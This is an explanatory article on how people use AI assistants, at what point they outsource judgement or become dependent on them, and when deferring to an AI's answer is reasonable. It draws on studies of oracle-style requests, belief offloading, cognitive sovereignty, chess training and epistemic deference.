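# Using AI as a tool, outsourcing judgement to it, and becoming dependent on it

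## What is handed over when a person asks an AI to help decide

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known assistants of this kind. A person types or speaks a request and within seconds gets an explanation, a draft, a plan or an opinion. The same assistant takes all sorts of requests, so someone can ask it to convert units and then ask it whether to leave a marriage.

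Most people would say that a person who asks an AI to convert units is using a tool. Asking it a question about a marriage looks more like handing over a judgement, and a person who could no longer settle such questions without asking would seem to have become dependent on the assistant. In everyday talk, "relying on AI" covers all three.

More than a billion people now use AI systems. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) gives the figure for one assistant, and OpenAI's *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports more than a billion weekly users across the company's products, which include ChatGPT. Counts like these may be too high. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI has acknowledged that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

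The best AI systems outperform experts on many tasks where someone can check the answer. Friar reports that one of OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly ninety years. A mathematical proof is among the easiest kinds of work to hand over, since a reader or a computer can check it line by line afterwards. Personal decisions are harder to check. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) study the personal questions people bring to LLMs and point out that many have no agreed right answer. The answer depends on the asker's own values, and on circumstances that keep changing and that nobody fully knows.

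### The stages of a decision

A person has been offered a better-paid job in another city and has a week to reply. Their father is ill and lives twenty minutes from their flat.

Deciding involves several pieces of work. Someone considering a move for a new job, for example, has to settle what they want from it, which might be more money or a way out of a job that bores them. They have to find out facts, such as rents and train times. They have to list the options, which usually include more than accepting or refusing the offer, since they could ask for a later start or for two days a week at home. Then they have to weigh the options and choose one. Ideally, they check some months later whether the result is what they wanted. People go back and forth between these stages, and may discover what they want only when they notice that finding a cheap rent doesn't make them happier about the move.

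A person can hand over any one of these stages and keep the rest. Someone who tosses a coin hands over only the choosing, and can easily take it back. People's feelings about how the coin lands tend to reflect what they already preferred, according to research that Cheng and colleagues cite. Someone who asks an LLM "what should I want from my career at forty?" hands over the aims but may do all the later work alone. Someone who asks, three months after moving, "was this a mistake?" hands over the checking.

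The amount of work a person gives to an AI is therefore a poor guide to which stages of the decision they have given away. In an extreme case, OpenAI's own research staff get 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) for every workday of human labour, according to Friar, while people still set the research priorities and judge the results. This is how the company describes itself to customers and investors, but it illustrates how people could hand over most of the work and still keep the aims and the checking. The person with the job offer, by contrast, could spend a whole weekend on research and then give away the choice by typing one short question.

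Four requests about the job, in rising order of delegation, show the difference.

| Request | What the AI does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| "What does it cost to live there?" | Gathers facts | Everything else |
| "What should I think about before taking a job in another city?" | Lists considerations | Weighs them and chooses |
| "Here is why I want to take it. Where is my reasoning weak?" | Assesses weighing that the person has already done | Decides what to make of the criticism, and chooses |
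| "Should I take it?" | Weighs and chooses, on aims it may have to guess | Accepts or ignores the answer |

The cost of living is almost purely a question of fact, and the person can check the answer in ten minutes against advertisements for flats. A list of considerations already involves some selection. If it includes salary, housing and career prospects but leaves out sick relatives, the person may give their father less thought than if they had written the list themselves.

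The critique ranks above the list because the order is based on what the AI contributes. A list leaves open how much each item matters, whereas a critique gives a view on whether the person's reasons are good. Ranking the requests by how much thinking the person has done might well reverse the order, since someone who asks for a critique has already done more of it.

A person who asks an LLM "Should I take it?" hands over more than the final choice. The LLM needs some idea of what the person wants in order to answer, and if they have not said, it has to supply one. LLMs seldom ask the clarifying question that a friend would ask. Cheng and colleagues write that they tend to fill in what is missing and commit to an answer. If the person has not mentioned their father, for example, the answer will leave him out, and its tone may not show that anything is missing. Cheng and colleagues call requests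 for an AI's verdict on a personal matter "oracle-style".

Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from separate users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. The definition excludes requests for objective information, so "should I take it?" would count and the question about living costs would not. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, whose examples include taking a job offer and moving to a new city, reports that career questions made up 26% of the 38,000, which is around ten thousand conversations. Such requests are a small share of what people do with LLMs, but the total is very large. The count doesn't show how many of those people did what Claude suggested.

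### Two older accounts

People were uneasy about asking a machine "should I?" long before LLMs. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of whatever the user typed and turning them into questions. The program was simple, and he was startled when people confided in it. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) follows the worry into Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. Weizenbaum thought that a computer calculates, by applying logic to arrive at a result, and that "judgment" was the wrong word for this. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some of them right. But he thought people ought not to give them such tasks,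 because the computer would always reach its answer on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum's description of a machine's decision as a calculation with only one possible outcome is dated, since an LLM may well answer the same question differently from one day to the next. His moral claim, that computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom, does not depend on that description or on computers making mistakes, so more accurate models do not refute it. Its weakness is that it helps only someone who already knows which tasks demand wisdom. Finding the cost of living in another city presumably does not, and answering "should I take it?" presumably does, but a critique of one's reasoning might or might not. He also wrote that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing", meaning that a procedure can produce a decision without anyone having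 chosen. He was already complaining that systems meant to help people with analyses and decisions had become indispensable to users who no longer understood them.

In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Risko and Gilbert (2016) define the term as physical action that reduces the mental effort a task requires, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. They ask what prompts people to offload and how it affects their thinking. Their metacognitive framework explains the choice to offload partly by people's beliefs about their own mental abilities. By this explanation, someone who believes they always make bad decisions has a reason to let an AI decide whether they should accept a job offer, even if that belief is false.

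Later experiments suggest that people are also fairly good at judging whether a tool is worth the effort. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* summarises findings that people fall back on memory when a tool becomes slower or more awkward to use, and turn to the tool when it becomes easier. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes an experiment by Gilbert in which people set more reminders as the task got harder, and remembered better for having them. Asking an LLM takes one typed sentence, and deciding whether to move city is hard, so on this reasoning we would expect people to offload such decisions a great deal.

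But that research mostly concerns patterns, word lists and things to remember. A phone reminder stores an appointment that its owner has already decided to keep, so it plays no part in that decision. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, make the same distinction between storing a phone number outside the head and getting a belief from outside it, because a belief goes on to guide what the person does.

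### Offloading, deference, reliance, dependence

*Cognitive offloading*, in the broad sense that suits AI, means using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an LLM, to reduce mental work. *Delegation* means giving a task or decision to someone or something else. A person who writes the pros and cons of a job on paper is offloading but not delegating, because they still do all the thinking themselves. Asking an LLM to come up with the pros and cons is both offloading and delegation. The person is *outsourcing judgement* when the AI weighs the options and chooses between them, rather than just supplying material for the decision.

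*Deference* is adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without settling the matter oneself. Suppose the LLM recommends the job on the grounds that the pension is better. If the person looks up both pensions, finds a large difference, and accepts the job for that reason, the argument has persuaded them. If they accept because the LLM recommended it, they have deferred. Someone who saw only the conversation and the signed contract could not tell which had happened.

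*Reliance* is acting on the AI's output, whether or not doing so is wise. Anyone who draws up a budget using the LLM's figure for rent relies on that figure. *Overreliance* is following the output when it is wrong, or without the checking that the stakes require. A person can therefore overrely on a correct figure, for instance by signing a two-year lease because of it without looking at a single advertisement. Cheng and colleagues note that studies of overreliance usually test whether people follow incorrect outputs on tasks with a verifiable answer, such as coding. "Should I take it?" has no verifiable answer, so overreliance on that question has to be judged mostly by whether the person checked enough.

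*Dependence* is reliance that a person can no longer readily do without, because their ability, effort or self-trust has weakened. Guingrich and colleagues describe how a loss of ability can lead to dependence. Saving passwords on a computer to spare one's memory is ordinary offloading. But when a person habitually relies on a tool, the skill it replaces may weaken until eventually they cannot do the task without it.

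How much a person uses an AI doesn't determine which of these words applies. An estate agent who has an LLM write forty property descriptions a week, but could still write them unaided in a few evenings, is a heavy user without being dependent. Someone who opens the assistant only three times a year, but cannot bring themselves to accept or refuse a job until it has told them which to do, is dependent on it for the decisions that matter most to them.

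Survey figures also show that frequent chatbot users don't necessarily ask for personal advice as often. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI advisers, asked its 121 participants about their habits. Fifty-two used chatbots several times a day, but only ten asked for advice on personal decisions that often, so at least forty-two of the heaviest users asked for it less often or never. Fifteen participants never asked for such advice, while 45% did so at least a few times a week. These are people's own estimates, from a small group who had signed up for a study of AI advice. They measure only how often people ask, and someone can ask daily without being dependent.

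Usage logs have the same limitation on a larger scale. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The same increase would appear whether people were finding more uses for a good tool or slowly losing the ability to manage without it. To tell these apart, one would have to know what people do when the assistant is unavailable. For example, if the service were down on the last evening, the person with the job offer might work through the decision on paper or might ask the employer for another day.

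## Where using a tool ends and outsourcing a judgement begins

An outage can expose dependence on AI, but detecting an outsourced judgement takes a different test, because someone can outsource a judgement in a single conversation while the service is working. Researchers have proposed several tests. The main four concern how the user words the request, whether the user controls and checks the content, what happens to the resulting belief, and who produced the reasoning. These tests often produce different results for the same user.

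### The wording of the request

Cheng and colleagues draw the line according to what the user asks for. They count a request as oracle-style if it asks for a verdict, or for an interpretation or a finished text on a personal matter. A non-oracle request asks for information or technical help, which the user then uses to reach their own interpretation or decision. They distinguish four tasks, two about what the user believes and two about what the user does, and pair an oracle role with an alternative for each. The example prompts are theirs.

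| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: gives a reading of a situation, a person or the user's own motives. "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: offers several possible readings. "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging what is right or fair | Evaluator: makes the assessment. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: sets out considerations and leaves the question open. "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
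| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: makes or approves a decision, or picks one course of action. "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: lays out options or consequences without selecting. "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself to others | Ghost-writer: determines what to say and how. "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: revises a text that already contains what the user wants to say. "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

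A user who asks an AI "Should I take it?" about a job offer is clearly asking it to act as a decision-maker, while "What are my options?" clearly asks it to act as a strategist. The user can see the difference before sending the question and can change one into the other in a few seconds.

Other requests about the same job are harder to classify. "Here is why I want to take it. Where is my reasoning weak?" would probably count as an evaluator request because it asks for an assessment, although the person has already done most of the weighing. "What should I think about before taking a job in another city?" wouldn't count as one, although the person may not have started thinking. Cheng and colleagues had similar problems sorting real messages. They classed a request for "a good place to start" as a strategist request because it doesn't call for one definitive answer. But someone with no plan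 of their own may well treat the starting point as the plan.

Two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages with one of the eight roles or "not applicable". Their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is respectable for a task like this. An LLM also labelled the messages and marked thirty as decision-maker requests. Each annotator labelled six of those thirty as strategist requests, so the border between asking for options and asking for a decision is fairly uncertain.

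Another weakness of the typology is that nearly all requests in its belief half fall into one role. In two public collections of conversations, over 90% of requests about understanding people or judging conduct were oracle-style, compared with roughly half of those about choosing or writing. Cheng and colleagues wanted thirty messages per role for the annotators' sample, but had only three contextualizer requests and six deliberator requests. Perhaps people hand over nearly all such judgements, but it seems at least as likely that "does this mean she's upset?" is how people phrase such questions, to friends as well as LLMs, and that many weigh the answer afterwards.

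Cheng and colleagues accept that a prompt cannot show what the user did with the reply, and they take no position on which questions are reasonable to outsource. The prompt also doesn't determine how the LLM will respond. The LLM can answer "Should I do a PhD?" with facts about doctoral programmes, or a request for options with a recommendation.

### Control of the content, and scrutiny of it

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) begins with two students who hand in the same paper. One used an LLM to verify citations, check whether a paragraph was coherent and challenge claims she was unsure of. The other started the assignment by prompting the LLM and built the paper's framework on its response. Counting how often each student used the LLM might not distinguish between them.

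For this reason Hossain separates the type of reliance from its intensity, which is how broadly and how often a student relies on LLMs. The type depends on how much control the student keeps over the ideas and how critically the student examines the output before using it. A survey of 382 undergraduates at an American public university produced four groups.

- Strategic writers (34.3%) use the LLM for a deliberate purpose, verify what it produces and keep full control of the ideas.
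- Instrumental writers (30.9%) give it limited jobs, such as rephrasing a complicated sentence.
- Dialogic writers (30.4%) develop text with it over several rounds while keeping authority over the result.
- Dependent writers (4.5%) hand over whole writing tasks and insert the output with little revision.

"Dependent" here describes a way of working, and such a student may still be able to write perfectly well without an LLM.

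On this account, the Dependent writer is clearly outsourcing, since the LLM supplies the ideas and the writer barely looks at them. Someone who keeps the scrutiny but gives up the control is harder to classify. A student who lets an LLM choose the thesis and the main arguments, then spends two days in the library checking every source, fits none of the four types. Hossain's own data suggest that the two dimensions can vary separately. In a factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, the items about checking output and the items about deliberate use formed separate clusters, although both belong to the Strategic scale.

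The evidence for the four types is uneven. Answers on the Instrumental and Dialogic scales overlapped so heavily that Hossain concedes the survey cannot separate the two statistically. Only 17 students were classified as Dependent. All the students rated themselves, which is a poor way to measure scrutiny because careless readers may believe they are careful. Of the 361 who answered an open question, 13% said they refuse to use AI on principle. These students were classified as low-intensity Strategic writers, although people who never use an LLM have no output to examine. The intensity score is also odd because it averages all twenty reliance items, including those about verification, so students who check more are scored as relying more.

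An odd result in the survey shows why the distinction between type and intensity is still worth keeping. Strategic writers scored lowest on every outcome, averaging 2.37 out of 7 on writing quality, for example, against 5.24 for Dependent writers. But Hossain points out that the outcome items all took the form "I use generative AI tools to" achieve something. A student who wrote an excellent essay alone would score near the bottom, because the items measure how much the AI contributed.

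### What becomes of the belief

Guingrich and colleagues start from the belief that the user ends up with. They call it "belief offloading" when an interaction meets three conditions, for some proposition *p*:

1. The person comes to believe *p* because of the AI's output. Its framing, synthesis or recommendation must be a non-trivial cause of the belief.
2. The person reasons from *p* or acts on it.
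3. The person's reasoning and actions stay in line with the original output over time and in other situations.

Their clear case is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an LLM which grocery store to go to. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain, and the newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" set. Had they consulted their own beliefs, they might have picked the cheaper Aldi. A second user asks for a nearby shop with good prices and good products, learns that Waitrose is closer but more expensive, and chooses Aldi. This user has offloaded only the search, because they brought their own criteria and weighed price against distance themselves. The word "should" doesn't distinguish the two cases, since both users asked where they should shop.

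Guingrich and colleagues are inconsistent about whether belief offloading requires the third condition, persistence. Their definition requires all three conditions, and they explain that persistence distinguishes offloading from relying on an answer once. A page later, they write that the first two may be enough. If persistence is necessary, nobody can tell on the day of the conversation whether offloading has happened. If it isn't, relying on an answer for a single trip to Waitrose counts as offloading.

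The conditions don't apply only to AI. If a chatty neighbour recommends Waitrose to the newcomer, the story can still meet all three. Most of what people believe comes from what others have told them, and people don't usually find that alarming in itself. Guingrich and colleagues argue that AI differs because human testimony passes on a belief that someone already holds, whereas an AI generates or frames *p* in a way the person would not have arrived at alone. This contrast doesn't hold up well. A doctor who combines a patient's symptoms and test results into a diagnosis has also produced something the patient could not have, while an LLM that reports a museum's opening hours has only passed on information.

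Unlike a neighbour, an LLM can influence people on a large scale, and the conditions don't cover this difference. Guingrich and colleagues observe that very large numbers of people consult the same few systems, so a change to one could push many people's beliefs in the same direction at once.

A more serious problem is that the three conditions also cover ordinary learning. Suppose a student asks an LLM why there is no largest prime number, follows each step of the proof, uses the result in an exam and believes it for life. The explanation caused the belief, the student acted on it, and it lasted. But the student can now prove the result, and so has hardly given judgement away. The conditions leave out the person's reason for holding the belief. Guingrich and colleagues come close to including it elsewhere, when they give endorsing a claim "primarily because an AI system endorsed it" as an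 example of offloading. Requiring this kind of deference would distinguish offloading from learning better than requiring persistence does.

### Whose reasoning it was

Konigsberg's *Cognitive Sovereignty* defines the term as the capacity to remain the author of the reasoning behind one's beliefs, judgements and conclusions. It has three parts. Displacement detection is noticing when a system is constructing one's reasoning rather than providing material to work through. Process connection is staying actively engaged with the evidence, the uncertainty and the effort. Authorship discrimination is telling a conclusion one has reached from one that was absorbed and then approved because it was coherent or agreeable.

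A calculator doesn't threaten any of these, because its user still decides what to calculate and what the result means. But someone who asks an LLM to construct an argument hands over the weighing of evidence. Konigsberg's hard case is a policy analyst who has an AI draft a position paper, reviews it, finds the logic sound and the evidence well organised, and approves it. She has examined the output critically, so she does well on one of the two dimensions in the student survey. But she did not produce the reasoning, and she may be unable to rebuild it alone.

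It is not obvious what the analyst has done wrong. Konigsberg allows that adopting an AI's reasoning can be entirely rational if the person is competent to evaluate it, understands the system's limitations and adopts it deliberately. The analyst might meet all of these requirements. She may still not realise what she has stopped doing for herself, and she may be losing the ability to do it. These are separate worries, because an analyst can know that the AI built the argument and still be unable to build another herself.

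Konigsberg's reply to the extended mind thesis also confuses whether a conclusion is the user's own with whether she depends on the tool. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it does the job that memory would do inside the head. Perhaps an LLM can be too, in which case its conclusions are the user's own. Konigsberg replies that a notebook stores beliefs its owner already has, whereas an LLM produces arguments that its user may never have formed. This is a good answer to the comparison with notebooks. But the reply Konigsberg considers most fundamental is that, wherever the thinking takes place, we can still ask whether the person is able to think without the tool. That is true, but the question is about dependence, and answering it doesn't tell us whether a conclusion she has already reached with the tool was her own.

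Nobody has yet built a measure of cognitive sovereignty, and Konigsberg concedes that the people who have lost the most may be the least able to notice. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports a test of something close to authorship discrimination. Participants came up with ideas and elaborated on them, with or without AI, and later tried to identify the source of each idea and elaboration. The odds of correctly attributing the elaboration were 65% lower than in all-human work when AI had supplied only the idea, and 63% lower when it had supplied only the elaboration. Using AI for both steps partly made up for the losses. Participants also overrated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for elaborations.

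When people mix their own work with an LLM's, it seems to be hardest to remember who contributed what. This is a problem for users who go back and forth with an LLM in the hope of staying in charge. But forgetting where an idea came from is a milder failing than never having reasoned about it. Many people thoroughly understand an argument without remembering which teacher taught it to them.

### Four hard cases

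Two friends have an hour before a film, and one of them asks an AI, "Where should we eat?" This is a decision-maker request. The friends act on the answer without controlling or examining it, but their belief that this is the place to eat lasts for about an hour, so it fails the persistence condition. They also know that the AI made the choice, so their cognitive sovereignty is intact.

The friends have still outsourced a judgement, and it seems harmless. A definition of outsourcing should allow for harmless cases. The wording test identifies when someone hands over a judgement, whereas belief offloading and cognitive sovereignty are attempts to identify the cases worth worrying about. The wording can mislead here too. If the friends ask where they should eat, but specify that it must be vegetarian, under fifteen pounds a head and within five minutes' walk, only one place may qualify. They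 have then made the judgement themselves and used the LLM to search.

Suppose the mother of a colleague, Ana, has died, and a user asks an LLM to "write a condolence letter to Ana". This is a ghost-writer request. Cheng and colleagues don't regard all delegated writing as oracle-style, and they leave out impersonal business letters. Their concern with personal writing is that a vague prompt lets the LLM choose what to include. If the user instead types out five memories of Ana's mother and asks for a letter that contains them, the LLM does more than edit a draft, because it writes every sentence, but the substance comes from the user. The typology has no obvious place for this request. It is easier to say who controls the ideas, because the user chose all of them. The belief conditions scarcely apply, since a person can send a letter of sympathy without forming any new belief.

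Ana might object to the letter anyway. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) explains that personal messages signal effort. A handwritten apology is more credible than a text message because it takes more effort to produce, and generative AI makes written signals very easy to fake. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected reactions from people who learned that AI had helped write what they were reading. One of them, commenting on a letter of encouragement to which AI had contributed only 30%, had just wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice".

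Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) instead saw AI help with personal communication as a sign of effort, and one almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. All the interviewees had used AI for such advice, so they may be more forgiving than most. The mother had also asked how to communicate, which is different from sending a letter the AI has written. Sincerity and outsourcing are separate issues, and a verse printed inside a shop-bought card might disappoint Ana just as much.

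Chess players who train with an engine are a useful case because researchers have measured what happens to them. Chess engines are not LLMs, and the typology doesn't cover chess because a chess position is not a personal matter. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, found that early chess computers helped players improve by standing in for scarce human training partners. The players still had to find their own moves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) puts their improvement at roughly 11 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players relative to one another.

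In a later experiment by Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues, 216 chess club members trained online for twelve weeks (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). Everyone played an engine set to their own level, and an app automatically alerted them at critical positions where there was a best move to find (Poulidis, *Research platform overview*). One group could also ask the app to reveal the move. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that this group's performance improved by 30%, against 64% for players who had only the automatic alerts.

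The control test works well here because it distinguishes an alert, which tells the player that there is something to find, from a revealed move, which finds it for them. The belief conditions work badly. A player who sees the revealed move, works out why it is strong and plays it for years meets all three, even though this is what training is supposed to achieve. The result also casts doubt on the idea that noticing overreliance is the main safeguard against it. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players with on-demand help were fully aware that they relied on it too much, but used it more and more anyway.

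The same request for AI feedback can also help or harm depending on when a person makes it. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online platform. AI feedback on successes lowered players' later performance and feedback on failures raised it, but players were far more likely to seek feedback after a success.

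**The user who always takes the first option.** This person asks for four options, reads the first and acts on it, but never asks the LLM what to do. Every request is a good example of a strategist request. Over a year, however, the LLM has in effect made all the choices by listing one option first. Guingrich and colleagues call this unintentional belief offloading, in which defaults and rankings steer a person who never sought a verdict. The scrutiny test also identifies this case, provided the user is honest about how little they read.

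A single choice can't show whether a user is judging an LLM's options or just taking the first one, since the first is sometimes the best. A long run of first choices is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because LLMs don't list options at random. If the order were random and the user ignored it, the chance of picking the first of four options twenty times in a row would be about one in a trillion. But an LLM that knew the user's tastes might put the best option first every time, and a user who compared all four carefully would then make the same twenty choices. To know who is deciding, we would have to know whether the user would have picked the same option if it had been listed third.

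### What a single request can show

Only the wording test can be applied before the user has sent anything. It takes no effort and reliably catches the plainest requests for a verdict. But it misses the user who always takes the first option, and it wrongly flags the friends who had already narrowed the choice to one restaurant.

The student survey asked about habits, but control and scrutiny can also be judged for a single decision or letter, though only once there is an answer to examine. A user can ask which of the ideas and criteria were theirs, and what they checked before acting. Of the four proposals, this one gives the most sensible answers in the hard cases and comes closest to measuring who weighed the options and chose.

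A user can partly check the belief conditions on the day they get an answer, but persistence takes weeks or months to show. They can see whether they acted on the answer and at least guess whether they would have believed it otherwise, although Guingrich and colleagues warn that a belief may feel independent when it isn't.

Judging whether someone has cognitive sovereignty takes the longest record of their behaviour. It is a capacity, and people can have it without using it on a given evening, as the friends did when they let an LLM choose the restaurant. The evidence would have to include work done without AI, and preferably someone else's view of that work, because Konigsberg fears, in part, that people will be unable to notice the loss. Someone who types "Should I take it?" can tell at once that they have asked for a verdict, and by the end of the evening whether they weighed the answer.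 It would take a series of such decisions to show whether they still do their own reasoning.

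## When following the AI's judgement is reasonable and when it is overreliance

Outsourcing a judgement is often sensible. Most people accept a mechanic's view on whether their car is safe to drive, and would do worse by working it out themselves. An AI's answer may deserve the same treatment. The argument for adopting it has three premises:

1. The AI is more reliable than the user on questions of this kind.
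2. The user can tell that it is.
3. The user wants the truth about the question.

The conclusion is that the user should adopt the AI's answer.

The third premise, which is easy to overlook, does not hold for a chess player in training, who wants to learn to find good moves. Someone who wants to know whether a mole is cancerous has no such reason to avoid relying on the AI, so whether they should follow its judgement depends only on the first two premises.

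### Depending on what others know

The philosopher John Hardwig defended deference to human experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. They had to take parts of their own paper on trust, as its readers did. Hardwig argued that if people have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, they have good reason to hold it too, even without seeing the expert's evidence. He concluded that refusing to think for oneself is sometimes rational.

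Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, attacks the ideal of solitary thinking more directly. Philosophers use "intellectual autonomy" to mean, roughly, the virtue of judging well when to rely on one's own thinking and when to rely on other people's. Levy objects to the name because people with this virtue mostly think with others or defer to them. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down" and then explain that, properly understood, it often requires listening respectfully. He would rename intellectual autonomy "intellectual interdependence".

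Levy thinks the old name does harm because it makes the advice to "do your own research" seem more respectable. When educated people mock those who give this advice, they usually accuse them of not having done any research. They seldom ask whether a layperson should be doing it alone.

Levy writes about people, but some of the reasons he surveys for thinking independently may apply more strongly to LLMs. One is that a group of independent thinkers may be more reliable than a group whose members defer to each other. If a thousand people ask the same LLM the same question and adopt its answer, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion. Another is that someone who has worked through a question can deal with a new objection, whereas someone who took an expert's word cannot know whether the expert had considered that objection. An LLM user can raise the objection with the LLM at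 any time, which few patients can do with their surgeon, but they then have to trust the reply.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

A user who accepts all three premises might still wonder what adopting the answer involves. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should pre-empt a person's own reasons, replacing them rather than being weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends this view to AI under the name "AI Preemptionism" and argues against it.

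The main argument for pre-emption concerns track records. Suppose an AI classifies moles correctly 95% of the time and a doctor does so 80% of the time. A mole is either cancerous or it isn't, so a doctor who gives the AI's verdict a lot of weight and their own some will side with their own in some of the cases where the two disagree. Unless the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong, the doctor will be wrong in most of those cases.

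Lange raises three objections that philosophers had already made to pre-emption by human authorities. The first is that an authority may lack a reason that the layperson has. Lange thinks an AI's record of success makes this problem worse, because users will assume that it has already taken everything into account. Someone who asks an AI about a job in another city may well assume this even though they didn't mention their sick father.

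The second objection is that pre-emption can trap people. A person who grew up trusting the wrong authorities needs to rely on their own reasons to get out, but pre-emption requires them to set those reasons aside. AI systems can also shape what their users see, and they rarely show hesitation or self-doubt, so users have fewer warning signs.

Third, a person who defers completely gives up their own grounds for a belief and may get none in return. Lange's example is a doctor who stops considering their own medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis. This objection seems weaker for LLMs than for the image classifiers Lange often has in mind, since an LLM will give reasons when asked, though they may not be the reasons behind its answer.

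Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason that the user adds to their own. The user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

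Otherwise, the user defers.

That last step brings Lange's view closer to pre-emption than it first appears. If none of the four conditions holds, the user's ordinary reasons make no difference to what they should believe. In practice, Lange's view differs by requiring the user to keep watching for exceptions. The person with the sick father meets the fourth condition, and can deal with it as Lange suggests, by telling the AI about him and asking again. But the fourth condition is also an easy excuse, because anyone who dislikes a diagnosis can think of something the AI might have overlooked.

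### How good an override has to be

Someone who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never lose accuracy by keeping their own reasons. The case for pre-emption, which means letting the AI's judgement replace those reasons, therefore depends on people weighing evidence badly. Simple arithmetic shows how well they would have to weigh it to avoid losing accuracy.

Suppose the AI is right with probability *q*. The user looks at each answer and sometimes overrides it. They turn a share *a* of the AI's wrong answers into right ones, and they spoil a share *b* of its right ones. The user's final accuracy is then

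*q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

The first term counts the right answers the user leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong answers they correct. A user who always follows the AI has an accuracy of *q*. Overriding the AI adds (1 − *q*)*a* and subtracts *qb*, so it helps only if *a*/*b* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*).

A recent medical study gives a realistic value for *q*. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests before settling on an answer. The Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians correctly diagnosed 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency admissions the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

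With *q* at 0.83, the threshold *q*/(1 − *q*) is about 4.9. Consider a doctor who corrects 40% of the AI's errors, which would be impressive on cases this hard. Out of a hundred cases, the AI gets 17 wrong and the doctor corrects about seven of them. If the doctor also wrongly overrides 5% of the AI's 83 right answers, they lose about four, and their final accuracy is 0.857. If they wrongly override 10%, they lose about eight, and their accuracy is 0.815, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone. The doctor catches errors equally well in both cases but overrides more correct diagnoses in the second. They break even when they override about 8% of the right answers, which is 40% divided by 4.9.

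The threshold rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate. It is 1 when the AI is right half the time, 19 when it is right 95% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, a user who changes one in a hundred right answers to wrong ones would have to correct nearly every wrong answer to do better than the AI alone.

The formula doesn't include the doctor's unaided score of 36%. A poor diagnostician could still improve on the AI by being good at spotting its mistakes, just as a proofreader can find misprints in a book they couldn't have written. So Premise 1 is not quite enough to justify complete deference, which also requires that the user can't tell the AI's bad answers from its good ones well enough to beat the threshold.

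The 83% score also has limits. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients. 박 cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas specialists or teams handle such cases in real hospitals. So the comparison gives a generalist facing a baffling case a strong reason to defer. It is weaker evidence that a specialist should defer, or that anyone should defer to a system that has only the user's description of the case.

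The formula also leaves out the time that checking takes. In the better of the two scenarios, the doctor gains between two and three correct diagnoses per hundred cases. If each check takes ten minutes, every additional correct diagnosis takes a little over six hours of work. That is well worth spending on a serious illness, but far too much for choosing a restaurant. The formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake either. A doctor who would much rather order an unnecessary scan than miss a tumour may reasonably override some of the AI's reassuring verdicts, even if this lowers their overall accuracy.

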